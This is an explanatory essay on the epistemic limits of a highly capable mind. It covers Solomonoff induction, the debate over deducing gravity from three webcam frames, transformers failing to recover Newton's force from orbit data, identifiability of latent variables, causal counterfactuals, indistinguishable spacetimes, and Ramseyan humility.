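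### What the solution requires

No computer can work out a reflective oracle's answers exactly. But Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer. The program builds up a table of answers to more and more questions, checks each table for consistency and goes back when it reaches a dead end. However long the program runs, even a highly capable mind cannot tell whether the current guess is already close.

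The players also have to share an oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they break ties and in what they do with programs that never stop, and two minds that had never met would be unlikely to resolve every such case in the same way. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to see what could justify it in general, though they suggest that members of a common culture might come close to sharing one.

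A mind predicting itself doesn't have this problem, since it can use one oracle for everything. Wyeth and colleagues describe an agent that chooses its next action by predicting what it will do later, instead of working out a complete plan. People arguably do this too, as when you take a job partly because you expect to work hard at it, without having decided how you will spend each day. With a reflective oracle, such an agent can assign some probability to the strategy it actually follows, so its beliefs about itself are at least consistent. This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, because the oracle is allowed to answer at random on exactly the questions where any definite answer would make itself false.

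If the players don't know what game they are in, even a grain of truth may not be enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know the rules. One keeps repeating heads, heads, tails while the other always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads, but he is almost certain that any change would mean never winning again, so he never tries it and never finds out that he is wrong.

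One remedy is Thompson sampling. Every so often, a player picks one hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to her credence in it, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes her try actions she would otherwise avoid. If all the players do this, the probability that each is making something close to a best reply approaches 1. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, and the players learn only about situations that keep arising. Two players who have settled into cooperating may predict each other's next move very well but have no idea what either would do after a betrayal.

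## How much evidence it takes to find a hidden law

A falling apple doesn't change course because someone has predicted where it will land, so a mind that studies nature instead of an opponent avoids the problem of the contrary lamp. Its main difficulty is getting enough evidence. Unlike Laplace's intellect, which already knew every force in nature, a highly capable mind would have to discover the laws from what it observed. People have argued for years about whether it could do so from a fraction of a second of video.

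### Three frames of an apple

The argument began with *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his warnings about AI. In the story, stars across the galaxy start flickering in a code that reaches Earth at one bit per second. After seven weeks people have about four million bits, which seem to form a picture of a scene in another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. People as intelligent as Einstein are common in this world, and by the fifth picture its physicists know roughly what they will see. The physicists stand for an AI system, and the slow, rather dim senders stand for us.

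Yudkowsky then claims that, in our own universe, a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. It would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but "under direct consideration". In Newton's theory, every mass pulls on every other, and the pull weakens with the square of the distance. General relativity, Einstein's later theory, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

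The third frame matters because two frames give only a speed. From three heights x₁, x₂ and x₃, taken at equal intervals Δt, you can estimate an acceleration:

a ≈ (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

But any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the mind would need a fourth frame even to test whether the acceleration is constant.

In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal grants that the mind would learn a great deal from the first frames, such as that the apple is an object in three-dimensional space. After that the returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds little to the first twenty.

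A steady fall also fits many laws. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could speed up by nature. Newton's explanation requires something offscreen that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its center millions of times farther away than anything in the picture. Even a mind that guessed this would not know how the pull depends on distance. Over a fall of one meter, the earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five under an inverse-cube law, a difference too small for any webcam to detect.

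Two apples in the same picture wouldn't help. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a meter apart, they attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Even with nothing else acting on them, each apple would move only about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (The acceleration in titotal's post is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) The webcam would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract.

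General relativity is harder still to detect. Astronomers confirmed it by noticing that Mercury's orbit shifts more than Newton's theory predicts, by less than a sixtieth of a degree per century, and that the sun bends passing starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

titotal opens the reply with one picture of an apple and another of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both pictures were generated by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

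### The defenders' answer

Yudkowsky's defenders think this treats the mind too much like a clever student solving a physics problem. They guess that a computer program could state general relativity, or the quantum theory of particles, in less than a kilobyte, which is about 8,000 bits. A few images contain millions of bits. As with the trick coin, 8,000 bits of evidence would be enough to raise a hypothesis from a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ to about even odds.

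They add that the images contain much more than the fall. The shading on the apple indicates where the light comes from, and drops of water on its skin bend that light. The mind could also reason that somebody must have built the camera, which rules out any laws under which nobody could exist. This argument works even for computer-generated pictures, since somebody built the computer, but it then applies to the programmers' universe rather than the scene in the picture.

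But most of the bits in a picture have nothing to do with gravity. As titotal points out, a better camera doesn't help in a dark room with the lens cap on. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

The defenders' estimate also leaves out most of what a program would need to produce the video. Besides the laws of physics, the program would have to specify the planet, the apple and the camera's position. A program that just moves an apple-shaped patch down the screen at increasing speed can leave out the planet, so it might be shorter overall than one with the right physics, even though its physics is much worse. Some defenders guess that a megabyte would cover everything.

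### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction that measures a hypothesis by the length of a program. Yudkowsky treats this method as the true limit on what a mind could extract from its data. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that it essentially solves the problem of learning from experience.

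The method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program p starts with a weight of 2 to the power −length(p), so each extra bit of length halves its weight. When data x arrive, the method discards every program whose output doesn't begin with x and adds up the weights of the rest:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means the data so far followed by a 1.

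Suppose you have seen twenty 1s, and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 1s forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints twenty 1s followed by 0s. The first has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the second, so the probability of another 1 is 32/33, or about 97%. If a 0 comes instead, the second program gets all the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the method as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

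A mind that reasoned like this would be considering general relativity before it saw any frames, because every hypothesis that a program can express has some weight from the start. Yudkowsky's claim, taken literally, is therefore true but rather weak. He and titotal disagree mainly about how much credence the theory would have. Titotal seems right that the apple's fall can't favor Einstein over Newton. The two theories predict practically the same motion, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1, and their relative credence still depends almost entirely on the lengths of their programs.

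### How good the predictions are

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method makes few errors if the data come from any process that a program could simulate, including one that involves chance. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. At each step, take the difference between the method's probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an endless stream of data, satisfies

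total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

apart from a constant that does not depend on the process. (*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) includes the factor of one half. Rathmanner and Hutter leave it out because they count the errors for 0 and for 1 separately.)

If the shortest program is 8,000 bits long, the total expected squared error is at most about 2,800. Being off by one half adds a quarter to that total, so the mind should expect to be that far off no more than about 11,000 times, ever. A single uncompressed webcam frame contains millions of bits. This is the best support for the defenders' view that a mind can learn a lot from a little data. But the program has to account for the entire stream, including the apple's speckles and the position of the camera, and the bound doesn't determine when the errors will happen.

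The guarantee is weaker if only part of the data follows a pattern. For example, every bit in a sequence might appear twice, as in 00 11 00 00 11, while no program describes the order of the pairs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) discuss such cases in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. The method learns to predict the second bit of each pair, but the known bound on its total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, rather than in proportion to it. They prove a much better bound for rules that a program can apply within a fixed time limit. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual errors may be far smaller.

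### Why nobody can run it

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. To find M(x), you need to know which programs eventually print x. Some programs run for a very long time before printing x, and others run forever without printing it, and no general procedure can tell them apart.

The contrary lamp also shows that no program can calculate the method's predictions. If one could, someone could use it to write a second program that always prints whichever bit the method gives the lower probability. The method's errors on that output would add up without limit, which Solomonoff's bound rules out.

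*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes the method as computable only in the limit. As you add the weights of programs that print x, the sum approaches the right value, but you can't tell how close it is because a short program with a large weight might still be running and later print x. The reflective oracle that Leike and colleagues constructed is similarly computable only in the limit.

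### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and this affects whether Newton's law or Einstein's equations count as shorter. Newton's law looks much shorter to most people, and titotal thinks it is. Some defenders reply that it looks that way only because we take flat space for granted. In a language with the geometry of curved spaces built in, Einstein's equations take only a few symbols.

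The choice of programming language matters little in the long run. A program that translates one language into another has some fixed length c, so switching languages adds at most c bits to the length of any hypothesis and raises the bound on the total error by at most about 0.35c. But if c is 1,000 bits, switching can change the starting odds between two theories by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 followed by 301 zeros. If both theories predict the same three frames of video, seeing those frames doesn't change the odds.

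One could design a language in which a bizarre law of gravity has a one-letter name. That language would be an odd choice, but a mind that called it odd would be relying on a sense of simplicity it had before it saw any data.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that a mind needs some such starting preference. Averaged over all possible data, every learning method does equally well. For example, suppose all eight possible sequences of three bits are equally likely. If the first two bits are 1 and 1, only 110 and 111 remain, so the third bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, and no method can predict it better than a coin toss.

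Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption behind this absurd, because they think our world is full of structure and a sensible learner exploits it. Anyone who has seen only black ravens, for example, expects the next one to be black. But they acknowledge David Hume's eighteenth-century objection that this reasoning is circular, because our reason for expecting structure in the future is that we found it in the past.

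If you toss a coin for each bit of the data, all sequences are equally likely and you can learn nothing from them. If you instead toss a coin for each bit of a program and then run it, you get Solomonoff's probabilities, which favor data that a short program could produce. Nothing in the data so far shows which kind of coin tossing, if either, resembles our world. Solomonoff's assumption seems much more sensible, and science would be hopeless without something like it, but a highly capable mind has to start with it because it cannot derive it from nothing.

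### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees good predictions, but the method provides no way to tell whether it has found the law. It averages over all the programs that fit the data, and very different programs can make the same predictions. Some laws may be impossible to tell apart with any data. A learner can also miss the law even when the data favor it over the alternatives.

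In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which lets astronomers predict where they will be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would also go from predicting orbits to finding the force behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, with 109 million adjustable parameters, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its only input was the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and it had to predict the next ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) above 0.9999.

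The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. In these simulations a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned the mass by watching. They therefore provided the true force at two moments in each test orbit, which left the network to work out how the force changes with distance. An algorithm then searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The algorithm found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. One was

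F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So the task was feasible for a learner that described the situation in the right terms.

They also gave a version of the task to three chatbots, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the results were poor. That test covered only five solar systems, and AI companies have since released much more capable models.

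An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that the networks instead learn the distinctions their task requires and miss others. Two different positions in Othello can allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves and found that they tended to treat such positions as alike. When the researchers had one network reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

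### What it took to get Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit network had failed, and found three assumptions that it lacked.

The first was that space is continuous. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

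This made its forecasts unstable. Small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this by teaching the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

The network now predicted well, but it worked like Kepler. Given the last 100 positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. So the researchers added a third assumption, that the future depends only on the immediate past, and let the network see just two positions. In Newton's theory the next position is roughly

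next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

With only two positions to go on, the network had to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. Liu and colleagues then checked how accurately they could read different quantities from the network's internal activity, again using R²:

| Past positions the network sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
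| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range forecasts because a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than two points. Anyone choosing between the networks by their predictions would have picked the one without the force. The force is more useful in new situations, such as when a second star passes by and the orbits stop being ellipses, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

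Their result is also less of a discovery than it may seem. They already knew that Newton's theory needs two positions when they tried a limit of two, and they knew to look for a force inside the network. All their simulated suns also had the same mass. In the earlier experiment the masses varied, so two positions would not have been enough to predict the third.

Still, the orbit data contained enough information to find the force, and the first network missed it because of how it learned. A highly capable mind could do much better with the same data, since a short program containing Newton's law would account for every orbit. In the apple example, the evidence is missing, so a better learner would gain much less.

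### Moving the weights

In 1798 the English scientist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a room. He hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out drafts. The earth pulls both balls straight down, which doesn't turn the rod. He then placed a lead ball of about 160 kg beside each small ball, and the rod turned slightly toward the large balls. When he moved the large balls to the opposite sides, the rod turned the other way.

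As titotal says, nobody performs an experiment like Cavendish's by accident. He also notes that two apples side by side might change the airflow in a way that pushes them together. More video of falling apples wouldn't separate this push from the gravity between them, because the two would always occur together. Cavendish chose when to move the balls and kept the air as still as he could.

Someone with such a balance can also double the distance between the centers of the two balls, which cuts the pull to a quarter under an inverse-square law and to an eighth under an inverse-cube law. One good measurement could therefore distinguish the two laws, which years of watching apples on the webcam would not do, because there the laws' predictions differed by two parts in ten million.

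Observation can be enough to find a law when the relevant quantity already varies in nature. Newton could not move the planets, but they orbit at different distances from the sun, and the way their periods increase with distance fits an inverse-square law. A highly capable mind would probably be very good at finding natural experiments like this in existing records, and at designing new experiments where the records were insufficient. It would still have to build the equipment for those experiments, such as a torsion balance, and wait for the results.

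## Hidden structure that no amount of data settles

Some questions stay open however much data of one kind you collect. Cavendish, for example, learned something by moving his lead balls that he would not have learned by watching them hang still for another year. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, put this more exactly. Let θ be the unknown quantity, and let P_θ be the probabilities that the possible observations have if θ is the true value. Then θ is identifiable if

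P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ only when θ₁ = θ₂

With unlimited data, you would learn the probabilities exactly, but nothing beyond them. If two values of θ give the same probabilities, you can't tell from the data which is correct, as with the two forgers.

For example, a computer program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is above zero. You see only the printed results. After enough results, you know that heads has a probability of 69%, which fits a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 200 fit equally well, because the probability depends only on the ratio μ/σ.

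### Rotating the hidden variables

Psychologists use factor analysis to explain people's test scores by a few underlying abilities. These are latent variables, which shape the observations without being among them. In the simplest version

x = Az

where x is a person's list of scores, z is the list of abilities, and A is a table of how strongly each ability affects each score. Suppose the abilities are independent of each other and Gaussian (they follow a bell curve), all with the same spread.

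Two theories could explain people's scores on a reading test and an arithmetic test. One is that each test measures its own ability. The other is that a general ability raises both scores, while a leaning toward words raises the reading score and lowers the arithmetic score by the same amount. In the second theory, general ability tends to make the two scores rise and fall together, but the leaning toward words exactly cancels this effect. If you plot everyone's scores on a graph, both theories predict the same round cloud of points.

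The same thing happens with any number of tests. If R is a rotation, then

Az = (AR⁻¹)(Rz)

and the rotated abilities Rz are also independent and Gaussian with the same spread. So the table AR⁻¹ fits the scores exactly as well as A does. Counting also shows that something is missing. With ten tests and ten abilities, A has 100 unknown entries, but the data supply only 55 equations, because averages, variances and correlations are all there is to know about a Gaussian distribution.

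The two theories make the same predictions because the abilities follow a bell curve. If each ability were equally likely to take any value within some range, the first theory would predict a square cloud of points and the second a diamond, and you could tell them apart at a glance. Independent component analysis recovers hidden variables that don't follow a bell curve. Mixtures of independent variables tend to be closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves, so the method looks for the combinations of observations that are furthest from one. It can separate two voices from the recordings of two microphones, but it can't recover how loud each speaker was, because a quiet speaker near the microphone sounds like a loud one farther away.

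### When the mixing can take any form

This success depends on the mixing being linear, which means that the recordings simply add the voices together in some proportion. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing can take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions. (The fuller journal version came out in 1999.)

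People's heights and weights show why. Rank each person's weight among people of exactly the same height, from 0 for the lightest to 1 for the heaviest. Tall people are as likely as short people to be in the top tenth for their height, so this rank is independent of height. You could explain the data by two independent hidden variables, height and this rank, or equally well by weight and a rank of height among people of the same weight. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, this leads to the absurd result that any observed variable can be treated as one of the hidden ones.

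Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to train neural networks to find the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape, size and position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that any set of independent factors has infinitely many alternatives that produce exactly the same images, and in which every factor depends on all the original ones. A network that separates one set therefore mixes together the factors of the others, and the images don't show which set is the true one.

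They also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting numbers and training settings together mattered more than the choice of method. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without looking at the true factors. The task isn't hopeless, though. The theorem covers all conceivable data, and Locatello and colleagues say that real images may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit.

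### What restores the answer, and at what price

One remedy is to use side information, such as the time of each observation. Suppose the hidden variables always mix in the same way, but their variances change from month to month. A formula that ranks weights by height in January's data usually won't give an independent variable in February, while the true hidden variables remain independent in both months. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that such changes can make it possible to identify the hidden variables even when the mixing is nonlinear. The proofs assume that the hidden variables are independent within each month and that their distributions change enough between months.

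Other results need no side information but restrict how the hidden variables are mixed. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) assumes sparsity, meaning that hidden variables affect only some of the observations. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) considers very smooth mixing of variables whose distribution has a sharp peak.

Interventions can also help, even in the Gaussian case. Suppose a school gives reading lessons to only some pupils, so that reading ability varies more while arithmetic ability stays as it was. The round cloud of scores stretches into an oval whose long axis points along reading ability. No number of scores from before the lessons could have revealed that direction. But this works only if the lessons change a single ability. If they also taught pupils to concentrate, the long axis would point in some other direction, and you couldn't tell this from the oval's shape.

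All these remedies replace missing data with an assumption about things nobody has observed. A highly capable mind might have good independent grounds for such an assumption, such as knowing how a microphone works, but it can't get those grounds from the data it needs the assumption to interpret.

### Which way the influence runs

Two lights on a control panel, one red and one green, are each on half the time, and they agree 80% of the time. The red light might control the green one, which copies it 80% of the time, or the green light might control the red one in the same way. A hidden switch might instead control both, with each light copying the switch about 89% of the time. In every case both lights are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, and each mixed combination occurs 10% of the time. You can't tell from these proportions which explanation is right, however long you watch.

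But you can switch the red light on by hand. If the red light controls the green one, the green light will be on 80% of the time. Otherwise the green light will be on half the time, because you have cut the red light off from whatever used to control it. Switching the green light by hand would distinguish the remaining two explanations.

Timing would also help. If the red light always changed first, the green light could hardly be controlling it, though a hidden switch with a slower wire to the green light could still be controlling both.

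Mistaking the direction or source of an influence can be dangerous. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors usually give it to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would.

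### What would have happened to this patient

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. The first rung covers what goes with what, such as how often treated patients recover. The second covers what would happen if you intervened, for instance by giving everyone the drug. The third covers counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

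Experiments answer questions on the second rung, but they can leave questions on the third open. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets a drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and Y = 1 means that she survives. Whether she does also depends on a hidden bit U, which is 0 for half of all patients and 1 for the other half. Consider two possible drugs:

- The inert drug does nothing, so Y = U.
- The mixed drug saves some patients and kills others, according to the rule Y = X xor U, which makes Y equal to 1 exactly when X and U differ.

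| Hidden bit | Inert drug: untreated | Inert drug: treated | Mixed drug: untreated | Mixed drug: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| U = 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |

With either drug, half the treated patients and half the untreated ones survive, so even a trial with a billion patients would find no difference between the drugs. When a patient gets the drug and dies, the trial can't show whether the drug killed her. If the drug was inert, her hidden bit was 0 and she would have died anyway. If it was mixed, her hidden bit was 1 and the drug killed her. The only direct test would be to go back and treat the same patient differently.

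Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical example to illustrate their causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal model, observations leave some questions about interventions open, and experiments leave some counterfactual questions open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem covers systems with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, in which no variable influences itself through others. This limit remains however much computing power or data you have.

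*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related theorem using a different measure of how rare the exceptions are. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is small in a topological sense.

### How far the theorem reaches

The laws of nature weren't drawn from a smooth distribution, so an exception with probability zero under such a distribution can still be the case we live in. For example, if a light is on exactly when its switch is on, you can also learn from experiments with the switch what would have happened if you had left it alone. Many machines are nearly this deterministic.

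Experiments that don't settle a counterfactual question can still narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose 90% of patients survive with a drug and 10% survive without it. Then 90% would survive with it and 90% would die without it, so at least 80% must be in both groups, and those are the patients the drug would save. The two drugs in the table are hard to tell apart because their average effect is zero, which leaves the widest possible range of answers.

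Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that their theorem is not an argument against causal inference. If you already know which variables can directly influence which others, you can often work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone. That knowledge has to come from another source, such as earlier experiments or the order of events.

A highly capable mind might also discover the hidden bit. If U turned out to be a gene, the mind could run a trial on patients who had it and would quickly see whether the drug killed them. This would answer the question because U would no longer be hidden. The same question can arise again if anything else that affects survival remains hidden. And if nothing determines who survives, there may be no fact about what would have happened to this patient. Some writers, including Philip Dawid, have doubted that such counterfactual questions are meaningful.

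### Universes that look the same from inside

In cosmology, the missing data can be out of reach. In general relativity, a spacetime is a model of an entire universe, past and future. Since no signal travels faster than light, an observer at a given place and time can observe only what lies within a limited region of spacetime, called her past light cone.

In 1977 the philosopher David Malament, building on work by Clark Glymour, asked what observers can infer about the whole universe from such regions. Here, one spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from another if every past light cone in the first has an exact copy somewhere in the second. Nobody in the first could then know that she wasn't in the second. Malament suspected that nearly every spacetime has such a counterpart, and Manchak proved it in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* (2008). The only exceptions,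 which allow a form of time travel, are spacetimes in which someone could observe the entire universe, including her own future, from a single event.

Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, explains the proof without technical language. The proof starts with any ordinary spacetime and an endless list of events whose past light cones together cover it. Wormholes then join infinitely many copies of that spacetime in a chain. Each copy preserves one of the light cones, because the wormholes are placed where they miss it. The chain is a different universe from the original, yet for every observer in the original, someone in one of the copies sees the same things.

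Even if everyone in the original universe pooled their observations, they couldn't rule out the chain. Assuming that the laws of physics are the same everywhere wouldn't help either, because every small region of the chain matches a small region of the original.

The relation isn't always symmetric. Someone in the chain who saw a wormhole would know that she wasn't in the original. Living forever can also make a difference. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, Malament notes, an observer who lived forever would eventually receive signals from everywhere. But at any moment she would have seen only part of that spacetime, so she could never settle the matter.

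### Whether induction can choose a universe

In *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, Norton (2009) compares us to an ant that can see only a small patch of a huge sheet of paper. The ant cannot tell whether the sheet is flat and endless or forms a cylinder a mile around. Norton argues that this shows only that the ant cannot deduce the shape. We cannot deduce from past observations that energy will be conserved tomorrow either, but we have good inductive reasons to expect it. Likewise, nobody has ever seen a wormhole, so we should expect not to find one.

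Norton is less satisfied with the justification for this expectation. Quantum theory gives a radioactive atom a probability of about 99.9% of decaying within ten half-lives, so a law supports the prediction that it will. General relativity allows both the plain universe and the chain, and gives neither a probability. You can appeal to simplicity, but Norton doubts that there are clear rules for what counts as simple. Some physicists prefer spacetimes with no missing pieces because they see no reason for a spacetime to end where it could continue. He replies that by the same reasoning the duplicates should exist too. He calls such inferences opaque because we can't see what supports them.

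Norton seems right on both counts. You can reasonably be confident that there is no endless chain of wormholes, just as you can that your neighbor is not a zombie. But that confidence comes from what you believed before seeing any data, and Solomonoff induction would only move the problem to the choice of programming language. The ant's problem is also harder than the wormhole case, because a flat sheet and a large cylinder are both simple. If our universe could have either of two shapes like these, and they differed only beyond the observable region, a highly capable mind might have no good reason to favor one.

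Manchak is suspicious of assuming that the part of the universe we can see is typical of the whole, because that part is so small.

### What mass does and what mass is

In *Ramseyan Humility*, David Lewis argued that we can never know what the fundamental properties of the world are, even if we complete physics. A complete physics would describe what mass does, such as how it resists a push and attracts other masses. According to *Three Arguments For Humility*, Lewis's thesis is that we cannot know which properties fill the roles the laws describe. "Ramseyan" refers to Frank Ramsey, who showed how to restate a theory so that a term like "mass" becomes "something that does such and such".

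Suppose there could be a world just like ours in which a different property, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls "schmass", does everything that mass does here. Every scale and telescope would give the same readings, so our evidence cannot show that we live in the world with mass. Similarly, someone who follows a chess game by reading a list of the moves can work out how a bishop moves but not whether it is made of wood or ivory. Du Bois-Reymond's first limit, on knowing the nature of matter, was much the same.

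Philosophers have raised several objections to the argument. Kelly (2013), in *Ramseyan Humility, scepticism and grasp*, discusses the suggestion that the argument is only ordinary skepticism in a new form, so that whatever answers doubts about the external world also answers Lewis. Leuenberger, in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, argues that Lewis makes false assumptions about language. Ann Whittle thinks Lewis's standard for identifying a property is too strict. On a more lenient standard, knowing that mass is the property that makes things resist pushes might be enough. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* replies that Lewis's standard is legitimate, even if others exist.

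Lewis himself allowed a possible exception, which *Ramseyan humility* (Majeed, 2020) examines. If all fundamental properties were qualities of experience, and having an experience revealed what its quality is, we could know some fundamental properties directly. Mary would then learn something about the basic makeup of the world by looking at a tomato. But this assumes that experience is everywhere in nature, even in electrons, and it relies on a strong view of what experience reveals.

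### When a difference makes no difference

A simpler reply is that mass and schmass are the same property under two names. If being mass consists in doing what mass does, then anything that does all of it is mass, and there is no further fact for us to miss. Lewis's conclusion depends on quidditism, the view that a property is something more than its role. Someone who finds the conclusion hard to believe can treat that as a reason to reject quidditism.

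This reply is tempting wherever no evidence could distinguish two hypotheses, and Norton makes a version of it about scientific theories. If it is very easy to show that two theories agree on every possible observation, he suspects they are the same theory in different words. The reply seems strongest against Lewis, because swapping mass for schmass changes only which property fills the role. It would also dispose of some questions about rotated abilities, if "general ability" and "a leaning toward words" were only another way of describing reading and arithmetic ability.

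It works less well for the spacetimes. The chain contains wormholes that the original lacks, and someone in the right place could travel through one. So the two are different universes, even though nobody in the original could ever rule out the chain.

The two drugs are harder to classify. No trial could distinguish them while U stayed hidden, and someone who cared only about survival rates could treat them as the same drug. But if U is a gene or some other real feature of the patient, the mixed drug does something in her body that the inert drug does not, so her family has reason to want to know which one she took, even if no one can tell them.

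## Whether events are undetermined, and whether any mind could predict them better

In the example of the two drugs, a hidden bit determined which patients survived. Physicists disagree about whether anything like that bit determines when a uranium atom will decay. Quantum theory, the physics of atoms and light, gives only the odds. An atom of uranium-238 has an even chance of decaying within about 4.5 billion years, and two atoms in the same quantum state can decay at very different times. If nothing in the present determines the moment of decay, the world is indeterministic, meaning the same laws and the same full state of the world allow more than one future.

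Whether the decay is determined is a separate question from whether a highly capable mind could predict it better than physicists now can. If the world is deterministic, the facts that settle the decay might be impossible for anyone to find out. The odds that physicists now use might not be the best ones available, even if the world is indeterministic.

Colbeck and Renner (2013), in *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes*, use chlorine to illustrate how predictions could improve without becoming certain. Chemists once gave chlorine's atomic mass as 35.5, then discovered that its atoms come in two kinds, with masses of 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one. The old figure was correct as an average, but someone who knew which kind of atom they had could give its mass more accurately. In the same way, a new theory might raise the chance of correctly predicting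 some quantum event from 50% to 75%.

### Coin flips from a deterministic rule

A baker stretches a square of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. If a raisin is at the point (x, y), with both coordinates between 0 and 1, this moves it as follows:

(x, y) → (2x, y/2) if x is less than 1/2

(x, y) → (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) otherwise

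Mathematicians call this rule the baker's map, and nothing in it is random. But suppose you can see only whether the raisin is in the left or right half before each step. If you write x in binary, its first digit after the point is 0 when the raisin is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Each step removes that digit and moves the others up one place. So if x begins 0.1011, you will see right, left, right, right. If the raisin is equally likely to start anywhere in the square, each digit of x is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the others are. The lefts and rights then have exactly the same probabilities as the tosses of a fair coin.

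Watching for longer doesn't improve your predictions. The digits that x loses become the first digits of y, so you can use your record to work out the raisin's height more and more exactly. But the future depends on x, and the record contains no information about x. A mind that had watched for a billion years would still give "left" a credence of one half. It would need a finer instrument to do better, and because the map is chaotic, each extra binary digit of x would give it only one more correct prediction.

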